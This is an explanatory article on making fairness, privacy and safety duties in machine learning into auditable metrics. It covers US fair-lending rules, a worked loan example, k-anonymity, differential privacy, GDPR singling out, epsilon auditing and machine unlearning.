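# Turning fairness and safety objectives in machine learning into auditable metrics

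## What an auditable metric is

A machine-learning system is a program that learns its rules from past data. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applicants, and hospitals to pick out patients for extra care. Laws in many places require these systems to be fair and safe, and many of the companies that build them have published similar policies. Few of these laws and policies give a formula or a pass mark, so anyone who must comply with them, or check that others have, must first turn the words into something measurable and then measure it in a way an outsider can verify.

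Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reviewed the AI policy frameworks that governments, companies and campaign groups had issued up to 2019 and noted that terms such as justice and fairness "do not map one-to-one" to properties that an engineer can build into a system. Privacy engineers have solved part of this problem in their own field with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a computation's output. For fairness, Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* counts more than twenty statistical definitions in the literature and finds no agreed standard for choosing among them.

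### Five parts of an answer

Suppose a regulator asks a bank whether the model it uses to approve or refuse loans discriminates. Even with the model and a record of every decision it made, the bank cannot answer until someone specifies five things: a property, a metric, a threshold, a data source and a checker.

An auditable metric starts from a duty, which is something that a law, regulator, settlement or published policy obliges an organisation to do or avoid. The property is the feature of the system that the duty is about, before anyone has decided how to measure it. In US law, "discriminate" can refer to two different properties. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others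 and lacks sufficient justification. A model that does not use an applicant's race can avoid disparate treatment and still have a large disparate impact.

The type of loan and, recently, the date determine which of the two a lender must avoid. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, changed the bureau's position on disparate impact in credit when it took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, the bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not permit tests based on effects, while the Fair Housing Act does. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the change to matter most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance, and much less for home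 mortgages. State laws on disparate impact remain in force. On the bureau's reading, the same gap in approvals from the same model could breach federal law for home loans but not for car loans.

The rule is being challenged in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026, and its complaint (NFHA, 2026) describes the rule as a break with fifty years of consistent authority. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced another suit in October, from the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. A bank that wants to measure discrimination in lending therefore has to write down which meaning of discrimination it is measuring, and under which law.

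The metric is a formula that turns data about a system into a number meant to stand for the property. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows from the social sciences the distinction between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and its operationalisation, the measurable quantity used in its place. One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for US courts. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests are recorded, but some people commit offences without being caught, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing. If arrests follow crime more closely in one neighbourhood than in another, they will measure reoffending less accurately in the second.

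Jacobs and Wallach add that fairness is "essentially contested", meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. The bank could compare the share of applicants it approves in each group, or how often it turns away people in each group who would have repaid. Two analysts who argue over these formulas disagree about what lenders owe to applicants, even if the dispute looks statistical, and more data will not settle it.

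The threshold is the value of the metric at which a system passes, fails or triggers a further obligation. Rules often omit it. For example, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), which cover lenders among others, define disparate impact as "a disproportionately negative effect on members of a protected class". The definition gives no figure for how large an effect must be to count as disproportionate.

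The same rules don't prescribe a data source. They list seventeen kinds of evidence that may be relevant, depending on the facts of the case, including applicant files, census data, surveys, and national, state and local statistics. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the trade group's complaint that a challenger can rely on broad population figures instead of a lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. The text of the rules partly supports this complaint. They allow national statistics and set no numerical threshold, but they also require empirical evidence that is not hypothetical or speculative, and they don't promise that a census table will be enough. The association filed its suit in September 2026, and until a court rules, a lender in New Jersey can calculate its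 gap in several defensible ways and get different answers.

Last, an audit requires someone other than the team that built the system to check a stated property against criteria fixed beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, which an organisation's own audit staff carry out, from external ones. Internal auditors have easier access and can catch faults before release, but companies rarely publish the findings, and outsiders put little trust in them. The choice of auditor also affects practical matters, such as whether the person who recomputes the figure can see the applicants' files or only a summary.

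This is also the order in which to do the work, because the choice of formula depends on what it should represent, and the pass mark depends on the formula. An organisation that starts with the data it already holds will usually end up measuring whatever those data describe.

### What makes a metric auditable

A number can have all five parts and still be impossible to check. To be checkable, it must also meet four conditions: an outsider can recompute it, the outsider can trace its inputs, someone set the criterion before the test, and it was possible for the system to fail the test.

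Recomputing a metric with the same model and records can give a different result if the computer's numerical settings change. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the model, the records, the cut-off score and the audit code fixed and varied the numerical settings under which the model ran. In one test, a language model with 24 billion parameters classified people by employment status. It selected 45% of them at full precision and 54% in a compressed 8-bit format, which also rounds the model's stored weights and is of a kind that companies commonly use to save money. The difference between the shares of men and women selected fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417. The audit tolerated a difference of 0.05, so on that measure the model failed at full precision and passed in the 8-bit format.

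Reversals like this are not routine. When Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic and not the model's weights, none of the verdicts they had planned to test without survey weights changed. Every verdict that did flip at the planned cut-offs was within sampling error of the cut-off, and the study gives no reason to think the compressed model is fairer. Still, if a report names the model and the dataset but omits the number format, an outsider may be unable to reproduce its figure.

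Tracing a metric depends on records. If a bank reports that it approved 44% of a group, an auditor should be able to trace that percentage back to individual applications and find out, for instance, whether the bank left out applicants who withdrew halfway. Verma and colleagues count the availability and traceability of data, decisions and logs as part of auditability. They write that many systems lack it because developers tend to regard documentation as slow and optional, particularly when working on several projects at once.

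The third condition guards against choosing the test after seeing the result. Zhang and Chu cite earlier work in which the same model received very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices, which would let someone "hack" the metric. They propose that the auditor declare the groups, weights, statistical tests and admissible numerical settings before scoring anything. For safety audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) also calls for criteria that the auditor sets in advance. The paper, which covers the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, reported that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set existed at the time.

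An auditable metric must be possible to fail. If a bank's policy is to "take fairness seriously", no observation could show that the bank had broken it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a better example, a hiring software company called pymetrics that let outside researchers audit its commitment to fairness. The company had tied that commitment to two kinds of discrimination in US civil rights law. For disparate treatment, this meant that the algorithm must not use certain attributes. An auditor can check the model's inputs for those attributes, and if any are present, the company has failed.

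ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, includes a usable test for vague criteria in its guidance on assurance, the work of giving an independent opinion on information such as emissions figures or compliance reports. A law is probably too vague to audit against on its own if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under it. New Jersey's definition looks likely to fail this test for a lender, since one analyst could use census figures and another the lender's own applicants, and each could cite the list of admissible evidence in support.

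ICAEW's solution is for management to write down how it has applied the law to its own case, and why, in a document called a basis of preparation. The auditor's opinion then refers to both the law and the document. For the bank, that document would record the first four of the five parts. The weakness is that the organisation helps write the criteria it is audited against. The guidance partly addresses this by requiring that the criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the people who rely on the report can read them. Those people could then at least see which metric the bank chose, even if they thought it was a flattering one.

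### Duties about outcomes, process and disclosure

Before choosing a metric, it helps to check what the duty requires, because some duties don't require a number describing the system's decisions.

An outcome duty concerns what a system does to people. Under New Jersey's rule, for example, a lending practice with a disparate impact is illegal regardless of the lender's intent, unless the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest and no less discriminatory alternative would achieve it. To check compliance with an outcome duty, an auditor needs a metric computed from the system's decisions.

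A process duty concerns what the organisation does. Under the same New Jersey rule, a lender whose practice causes a disparate impact through an outside vendor's system must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the system complies. An auditor would look for evidence of those steps in contracts, test reports and correspondence. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on process duties, including requirements for risk management, data governance and technical documentation. A company can complete every required step and still run a system with a large gap between groups, so a clean process audit provides little information about the outcome.

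A disclosure duty obliges an organisation to collect or publish information. For example, a CFPB rule with a compliance date of January 1, 2028 requires lenders to collect and report data on credit applications from small businesses. An auditor checks whether the figures are complete and correct. A lender satisfies the duty by reporting accurately and breaches it by reporting nothing, whether or not there is an alarming gap between groups of applicants.

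Mixing these up can easily lead to measuring the wrong thing. For example, a bank cannot answer a question about outcomes with meeting minutes, no matter how many it provides.

### A small lending example

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for loans. In group A, 600 people would repay, compared with 400 in group B. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

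| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay | 400 | 600 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 320 | 480 |
| All approved | 560 | 440 |

In this case, a "positive" is a prediction that the applicant will repay, which leads the bank to approve the loan. It is a true positive if the applicant would repay and a false positive if they would default. False positives cost the bank money, while false negatives deny loans to creditworthy applicants.

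Counts alone can mislead when the groups differ in make-up, so analysts usually convert them into rates. The true positive rate is the model's approval rate among people who would repay, which is 80% in both groups (480 of 600 in group A and 320 of 400 in group B). The false positive rate is its approval rate among people who would not repay, which is 20% in both groups (80 of 400 in group A and 120 of 600 in group B). Group B has 50% more false positives than group A but the same false positive rate, because it contains more people who would default.

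The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, whether or not the decision was right. For group A it is (480 + 80) / 1,000, or 56%. For group B it is (320 + 120) / 1,000, or 44%.

An auditor can compute a selection rate from just the decisions and each applicant's group. To compute the true and false positive rates, the auditor must also know who would have repaid, and a real bank learns that only about the people it lent to. Its records would not show that the model was wrong to reject the 200 creditworthy applicants in this example.

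If asked whether the model discriminates, the bank could point out that people who would repay are equally likely to be approved in either group. A representative of group B could reply that the group's members get fewer loans. Both statements are correct readings of the table, but metrics based on them can conflict.

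## How privacy duties became testable properties

Engineers once had the same problem with privacy law that they now have with fairness law. Statutes required organisations to protect people's identities but gave no formula for deciding when they had done so. Computer scientists proposed several formulas and found that some of them measured the wrong thing.

### A checklist and an expert

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to a privacy rule that limits how hospitals and insurers use and share patient records. The rule does not restrict health data that has been properly de-identified, and it gives organisations two ways to de-identify it. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation deletes eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, full birth dates and most geographic detail below state level. It must also have no actual knowledge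 that the remaining data could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training must find that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and document the methods and results.

Neither route provides an auditable metric. Anyone can check whether a file passes or fails the eighteen-item Safe Harbor list, but that check doesn't measure how easily a stranger could recognise a patient. Expert Determination requires this risk to be "very small" but sets no number, so two competent experts could examine the same file and disagree.

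A Massachusetts case that predates the HIPAA privacy rule shows how the data left after names are removed can still identify people. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, recount how the state's Group Insurance Commission released the health records of state employees in the mid-1990s. The commission removed names, addresses and social security numbers, but left in sex, ZIP code and date of birth. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. Six people in Cambridge shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney identified the governor's medical records and sent them to his office. She later estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to uniquely identify 87% of the US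 population.

Safe Harbor now removes the full birth date and the five-digit ZIP code, which would stop that attack. But as a dataset gains columns, nobody can work out in advance which combinations will identify people. Fioretto and colleagues list later failures involving AOL's search logs, Netflix's film ratings and mobile phone locations.

### k-anonymity

In 1998 Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity, which an auditor can test by counting rows. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on the quasi-identifiers, the columns that an outsider might link to another source. Fioretto and colleagues give an example with eight state employees and k = 4. The data holder cuts each ZIP code to its first two digits and replaces each age with a ten-year band, which leaves two groups of four matching records. A larger k hides people in bigger groups but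 makes the data less useful.

The number k is easy to audit because an auditor can set the required value beforehand, an outsider can recompute it, and a file can fail to meet it, but it is a poor measure of privacy. Suppose the file also lists credit scores, and the four people in one group have scores of 590, 597, 613 and 650. All four scores count as "fair" in the usual US bands, so anyone who knows that an employee named Marcia is in the group learns that her credit is fair without finding her row.

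Marcia is also a customer of a company that helps people improve their credit, and this company sells its own 4-anonymous file. In that file, the group with her age band and ZIP prefix has scores of 376, 613, 727 and 815. If Marcia is known to be in both files, her score must be 613, the only score that appears in her group in both. Each file passes the test when an auditor checks it on its own.

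Exact statistics can leak in the same way. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company that reports an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, then hires Rick and reports $505,000 for 26. Total payroll rose from $12,500,000 to $13,130,000, so Rick earns $630,000. If the company had added random noise to each average, nobody could have been sure how much of the change was due to Rick.

### Differential privacy and the coin-flip survey

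Cynthia Dwork and colleagues worked out how much noise is enough in 2006, when they defined differential privacy. Their definition applies to the computation that produces a release. Let M be a computation with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

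Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ (delta) is zero, changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. This factor is about 1.1 when ε (epsilon) is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10, which is hardly a limit. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the factor.

Randomised response, a survey method that Warner proposed in 1965, is a simple example. A researcher wants to know how many people have done something embarrassing. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

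Someone who has done it says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4, so both answer truthfully with probability 3/4. Each answer is three times as likely from a person for whom it is true as from one for whom it is false, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If an onlooker initially thought there was a 10% chance that a respondent had done it, hearing "yes" raises that to 25%. The onlooker has learned something, but the respondent can still plausibly deny having done it.

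The researcher can still estimate the total. If 300 of 1,000 people have done it, the expected number of "yes" answers is 3/4 × 300 + 1/4 × 700 = 400. Working backwards from 400 gives 300. The estimate has some random error, which shrinks as a share of the total when more people take part.

Differential privacy limits what a person's record adds to a data release, but it does not stop people from learning general facts about the world. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums, but the study would have reached the same finding without that smoker's data. Fioretto and colleagues therefore do not count this as a breach of privacy, though the smoker may well be worse off.

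The definition also covers multiple releases, the situation that defeated k-anonymity. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, sets out the basic rule that two releases with guarantees of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂. An organisation can therefore keep a running total, its privacy budget. If a respondent goes through the coin-flip survey twice, the bound rises from ln 3 to 2 ln 3 and the factor from 3 to 9. The protection weakens at a known rate, and no later analysis of the released data can weaken it further unless it uses the original records.

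### Singling out under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to call their data anonymous. Critics charge that some use technical guarantees to escape regulation. The GDPR does not define anonymity precisely, but Recital 26, one of its explanatory notes, says to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, "such as singling out". *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) turned "singling out" into a mathematical test.

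One effort to make privacy duties testable started from guidance by the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection. Under that guidance, identifying a person means distinguishing them from everyone else in a group, even without a name. The working party cited a dataset of time-stamped locations in which four points were enough to pick out 95% of the people.

In Cohen and Nissim's model, a dataset has n records drawn independently at random from some population. An attacker sees what the organisation releases and writes a description, such as "born on March 15". The description isolates someone if it fits exactly one record in the original dataset.

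It would be natural to demand that no attacker can isolate anyone, but no release could meet that standard, because an attacker can succeed without looking at it. Among 365 randomly chosen people, the chance that exactly one was born on March 15 is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

If a description fits a share w of the population, the probability that it fits exactly one of n records is n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1). Cohen and Nissim call w the weight of the description. The probability is highest when w = 1/n, where it is close to 1/e, or 37%, for any dataset of reasonable size.

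A test therefore has to measure whether the release helps the attacker do better than this baseline. A flat baseline of 37% would be too lenient, since an organisation that published its first record in full 20% of the time would pass. Cohen and Nissim instead make the baseline depend on how specific the description is. In their example, an attacker describes a Dutch-speaking vegan concert pianist born on March 15. If one person in a million fits, the chance of isolating somebody by luck among 365 people is about 0.04%, so an attacker who manages it 10% of the time must be getting help from the release.

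Cohen and Nissim call an attack "predicate singling out" (a predicate is a yes-or-no description) if it beats the baseline by a significant margin. A release method is secure if no attacker can do this.

K-anonymity fails this test. Software that makes data k-anonymous usually tries to keep as much detail as possible, so each group in the file has a very specific description that fits only about k people. The attacker adds an arbitrary condition that about one person in k would meet. The combined description fits exactly one member of the group about 37% of the time, as with the birthdays, but is so specific that the baseline is close to zero. The attack takes little computing power and no knowledge of the population, though the data must be varied enough and the file detailed enough. Some methods describe each group as a range from its lowest record to its highest, so the endpoints are real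 people's records and the attacker can succeed every time.

Differential privacy passes the test for singling out. The proof treats singling out as a kind of overfitting, in which a description fits the dataset much better than it fits the population, and differential privacy limits this mismatch. When δ is zero, the chance of isolating someone in a dataset of n records, using a description that fits at most a fraction w of the population, is at most n × e^ε × w. For 365 records, an ε of 1 and a description that fits one person in a million, that limit is about 0.1%.

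The working party had reached a different view in its 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques. It concluded that singling out was no longer a risk with k-anonymity, but said only that it "may not" be one with differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim argue that a definition of singling out can contradict the opinion without being wrong, even if the opinion shows what the regulators meant by the term. To their knowledge, no mathematical analysis supported the opinion, and they consider it a mistake to define privacy as whatever a particular technique provides.

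Cohen and Nissim have the stronger argument, since the attack does what the working party itself describes as identifying a person. But a theorem cannot bind a regulator, and they accept that someone could formalise the same text differently. Their stated aim was to make a legal claim of anonymity "mathematically falsifiable", and an organisation that relies on k-anonymity can now at least see which assumption it would have to dispute.

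Passing the test is also not enough to make data anonymous, because the working party named two other risks: linking records about the same person and inferring facts about someone. Releases that are each secure against singling out can expose a record when combined. Cohen and Nissim construct a pair in which one release reveals an encryption key and the other reveals a record encrypted with that key. Less contrived releases can have the same problem, such as exact counts. A single count is secure, but an attacker with enough well-chosen counts can isolate a record almost every time, and the number needed grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the dataset's size.

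### Testing the rule itself

A later paper by Cohen, Altman and colleagues, *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024), tests rules rather than techniques. It treats an anonymity rule as a list of the computations whose results an organisation may release, and sets out requirements that any sensible list must meet. For example, the list should exclude a computation that copies out the raw data and include one that prints "0" whatever the data.

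The requirements come from six principles. A rule should set conditions on the process that produces a release, apply to any format, and protect people against the effects of including their data. It should also account for combined releases, not depend on keeping the method secret, and assume as little as possible about who will use the results. The table shows how three possible rules perform on some of the resulting tests.

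| Test of the rule | k-anonymity | Security against singling out | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids releasing the raw data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows some informative releases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows anything computed from a permitted release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holds up when the method is public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holds up when releases are combined | No | No | Yes |
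| Counts a release as related to a person whose data strongly affect it | No | No | Yes |
| Counts a release as unrelated to a person whose data barely affect it | No | Yes | Yes |

Differential privacy passed every test, but this is less surprising than it looks. Kobbi Nissim, who co-wrote both this paper and the one on singling out, helped invent differential privacy, and several of the tests closely resemble properties that its inventors built into it. A reader who rejects the principle of protecting people only against the effects of including their data would also reject some of the tests. The failures of k-anonymity are harder to dismiss, because a rule that permits a release but forbids a summary of it is difficult to defend.

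The same method exposes a problem with the working party's third risk. Under a strict reading of "inference", a release must not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Cohen and colleagues point out that this would ban the study of smoking and cancer, and any useful release. Regulators also differ on how determined an attacker to assume. The French authority requires identification to be impossible in practice by any means, whereas draft UK guidance lets an organisation consider how likely anyone is to want to try.

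### Auditing a claimed epsilon

An auditor can't confirm differential privacy by looking at a released table, because the definition depends on how the output would have varied with different data. The auditor can instead check the mathematical proof and the code, or attack the system and see whether the attack works better than the claimed ε allows.

For such an attack, the auditor picks a record and runs the computation many times, sometimes with the record in the data and sometimes without it. After each run, a test looks at the output and guesses whether the record was included. Here the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the record in which the test says "included", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for runs without it. If S is the set of outputs that lead to the guess "included", the definition of differential privacy gives

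TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the test has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is small enough to ignore. Then ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. If the vendor claimed an ε of 1, that would be false, because at that ε an attack with a 1% false positive rate can have a true positive rate of at most about 2.7%.

The auditor can only estimate these rates, so the bound must allow for sampling error. With 1,000 runs of each kind, 300 correct detections and 10 false alarms, a cautious calculation at 95% confidence gives a true positive rate of at least about 27% and a false positive rate of at most about 1.8%, which lowers the bound from 3.4 to about 2.7. With 100 runs of each kind and the same detection and false alarm rates, the bound drops to about 1.4.

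An attack can only give a lower bound on privacy loss. If it fails, the system may be private, or the attack may have been weak and a better one could succeed. An upper bound has to come from the proof, and it holds only if the software meets the proof's assumptions.

Auditing from outside is especially hard for machine learning, where a single run can mean training a whole model. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that differential privacy protects against worst cases, which are rare and hard to detect. According to the paper, a privacy guarantee is nearly impossible to estimate from a few samples, and difficult to estimate at all without access to the training procedure. An external auditor would therefore usually need the developer's cooperation.

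A correct ε can still be misleading. Near and Darais's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they differ in δ or in the unit of privacy. For a shop, the unit could be one purchase or a customer's whole history. An ε of 1 per purchase adds up to 50 for a customer who made 50 purchases. The draft also warns that a leak of the raw data would nullify the guarantee.

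Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the guidelines in March 2025. They are guidance, not yet a standard that a product can pass or fail. NIST had described the draft as a first step towards standards and certification, and when it announced the final version, it still named a lack of standards as an obstacle to using differential privacy effectively. In a diagram that NIST published with the draft, the factors to evaluate form a pyramid, with the exposure of data during collection at the base and ε as a small block at the top, so an auditor who checks only ε would miss most of the factors.

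### Who chooses epsilon

The mathematics shows the consequences of each value of ε but doesn't determine which value is acceptable. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, said in NIST's announcement, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." A low ε means more noise, which could hide a disease outbreak in a small town or distort the population count that determines a school's funding. Someone must weigh these harms against the risk to the people in the data.

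In practice, engineers often look at the privacy parameters others have chosen. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) report in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that informal lists of past deployments are becoming de facto benchmarks. In December 2025 they proposed that NIST host a public registry, building on an existing one with more than 30 entries. Dwork and two co-authors called for something similar in a 2019 paper that urged organisations to "expose your epsilons".

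A registry would let a reviewer see that a company's ε is ten times higher than that of comparable projects. It might also push companies to explain their choices. But a common value can still be a bad one, and the value used for a census is a poor guide to what is right for a dating app. Choosing ε remains a policy decision, even when an engineer copies the value from a list.

### Data minimisation and erasure

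Other privacy duties have only partly become testable. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023) sorts the contents of 25 privacy and data protection laws from around the world into rights and obligations. These include the right to have one's data deleted and the duty of data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires.

The procedural part of such rights is easy to test. To test the right to see one's own data, researchers have sent companies real requests and counted the replies. In one study that Birrell and colleagues cite, between 19% and 28% of mobile apps failed to handle a request within the GDPR's 30-day limit. An outsider could time deletion requests in the same way, but would need access to the company's systems to check that the data are gone.

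Machine learning makes deletion harder to define, because removing a record from a database does not remove the record's influence on a model already trained on it. Fioretto and colleagues describe a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained on users' private messages. The company had tried to remove personal information, but the chatbot still repeated parts of real conversations.

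Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a person's influence from a trained model. The natural benchmark is the model the company would have if it had never used that person's data. Retraining from scratch meets this benchmark but can be very expensive, so engineers look for cheaper changes that produce nearly the same result. They can define "nearly" by applying the inequality from differential privacy to the probabilities of getting any given model by unlearning and by retraining.

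This gives erasure a property and a metric, but not a threshold or a way to check it. A legal duty to delete data doesn't specify how small ε must be, or whether a trained model counts as personal data. An auditor also can't tell from a single finished model what retraining would have produced. If a company trained the model with strong differential privacy, no one person's data had much influence on it, but whether that satisfies a request for erasure is a legal question.

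To test data minimisation, a bank could delete a field from its loan data, retrain its model and measure the loss in accuracy. If accuracy doesn't fall, the bank will struggle to argue that the field was necessary. The result depends on how the bank defines its purpose, how it measures accuracy and how much loss it should have to accept. Fields can also substitute for each other. A model might stay accurate without income or without occupation but not without both, and then the test doesn't determine which one the bank should drop.

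### What carries over to fairness and safety

Attempts to define privacy made more progress once researchers named a specific failure, such as an attacker isolating one record, and asked how often it could happen. Fairness and safety teams can also name failures that an auditor can count, such as a model refusing creditworthy applicants in group B more often than in group A, or a chatbot explaining how to make a poison. If a team states a limit on how often the failure may happen, others can produce evidence that the system exceeds it, as they can with a claimed ε in differential privacy.

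Policymakers can also set a parameter for fairness. In an earlier paper, *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier of Fairness*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a regulator choose a privacy limit ε and a fairness limit γ (gamma) together. The fairness limit is the largest permitted difference between the rate at which a model gives a particular result to one group and the rate for everyone else. In the loan example above, the difference in approval rates is 0.12.

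To inform the choice, the researchers train many models and plot the best achievable combinations of privacy, fairness and usefulness. One of their systems predicts an attribute from photographs of faces and can decline to answer to stay within its limits. With ε at 3 and γ at 0.05, it answered 84% of queries. When the researchers relaxed γ to 0.1, it answered 89% and its accuracy rose by 1.5%. They write that the choice between the two settings "is not a technical one" and should be left to the decision maker.

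In their 2024 paper, Yaghini and colleagues add enforcement by modelling regulation as a repeated game between a company, a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator. Each regulator measures how far the company's model exceeds the fairness or privacy limit and sets a penalty in proportion to the excess. The company then chooses the model that minimises its error rate plus the penalties. If the penalties are too low, the company treats them as a cost of doing business, and if they are too high, it may leave the market.

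In simulations with a gender classifier, regulators who announced their limits before the company acted could enforce an ε that was 4.0 lower on average. This is a large effect, because lowering ε by 4.0 divides the factor e^ε by about 55. But the simulations assume that all parties know the same trade-off curve, and they estimate privacy from separately trained models, which avoids the difficulty of auditing a finished one. Real regulators would start with much less information. The result supports setting limits early but doesn't show what they should be.

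*Teaching the FATE Community about Privacy* (Hong, 2023) draws lessons for fairness from about 20 years of work on privacy. Hong judges that laws backed by fines did the most to improve privacy. Voluntary standards repeatedly failed, in part because nobody enforced them. One example is Do Not Track, a browser setting that lets users ask websites not to track them. Hong also notes that the lack of clear metrics for comparing the fairness of different systems makes it hard for customers to reward the fairer one.

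Privacy guarantees carry over less well to fairness. A differentially private computation is private for any dataset, whereas a fairness metric depends on the population. Suppose the loan model kept its true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, but the share of group B who would repay rose from 40% to 55%. The group's selection rate would rise from 44% to 53%, and the gap with group A would shrink from 12 percentage points to 3. The same model would then pass a test with γ = 0.05 that it had failed before. A passing model can also start to fail, so a fairness result needs a date and a description of the population.

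Fairness metrics also don't add up across steps the way ε does. A bank might use two checks in a row, each of which would pass exactly half of each group if applied alone. In group A, the same people pass both checks, so half of the group gets a loan. In group B, the two results are independent, so only a quarter does. Each check selects both groups at the same rate, yet members of group A are twice as likely to be approved. An auditor therefore has to measure the whole process and cannot combine certificates for its parts.

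Privacy protection can make fairness harder to measure, because the same amount of noise matters more in a small group. Watson gives the standard deviation of the noise in a privately released rate as about √2/(ε × n) for a group of n people. With an ε of 0.1, that is 0.14 percentage points for 10,000 people and 14 points for 100. With noise of that size in the smaller group, an auditor could not tell whether a gap between groups was below 5 points. Meta's compliance figures for housing advertisements also contain privacy noise.

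It is less clear that private training makes the models themselves less fair. Watson says it affects minority groups disproportionately, but the results Watson reproduces from one experiment on income data are mild. The gap between groups was 0.131 for an ordinary neural network and 0.136 for a private one with an ε of 0.1, a difference within the margin of error. Training a network for both privacy and fairness reduced the gap to 0.048 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

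The completeness of differential privacy is the hardest part to copy for safety. Differential privacy limits every possible attack on a release, including attacks that nobody has invented, because its inequality must hold for every set of outputs. It can do this because it covers only one kind of harm, the effect of adding or changing a person's record. A general-purpose chatbot can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and no one has a complete list of them. A developer can measure how often the chatbot explains how to make a poison and set a limit on that rate, but this doesn't limit how often it will give dangerous medical advice or help someone write a fraudulent email.

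## Turning the wording of a duty into a measurable property

Cohen and Nissim took the phrase "singling out" from a recital of the GDPR and worked out what an attacker would have to do to single someone out. A team with a fairness duty can work similarly. It quotes the operative words, identifies whom they protect and from what, lists the properties they could mean, tests each property, and records what the chosen metric leaves out.

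### From the words to a list of properties

The operative words of a rule are the ones that determine whether someone has broken it. For a mortgage lender in New Jersey, they include "a disproportionately negative effect on members of a protected class" and the exception for a necessary practice with no less discriminatory alternative. These words are worth copying exactly because paraphrases tend to omit part of the rule. For example, "do not use race" leaves out the word "effect", and "approve all groups equally" leaves out the exception.

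The team then asks whom the duty protects and from what. "Members of a protected class" could mean only the people who applied, or could also include people who never applied because the lender did not advertise in their neighbourhood. A "negative effect" could be a refusal, a higher interest rate or a smaller loan. If the lender approves everyone but charges one group half a percentage point more interest, a comparison of approval rates will show no gap.

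Once the team has named the harm, it can list properties that might amount to avoiding it. Each of these four candidates has a weakness.

| Candidate property | How it could hold while the harm continues |
|---|---|
| The model does not use race | ZIP code or another input carries much of the same information |
| The model approves similar shares of each group | The lender charges one group more |
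| The model approves similar shares of the creditworthy applicants in each group | A group with fewer creditworthy applicants still gets fewer loans, as group B did in the earlier example |
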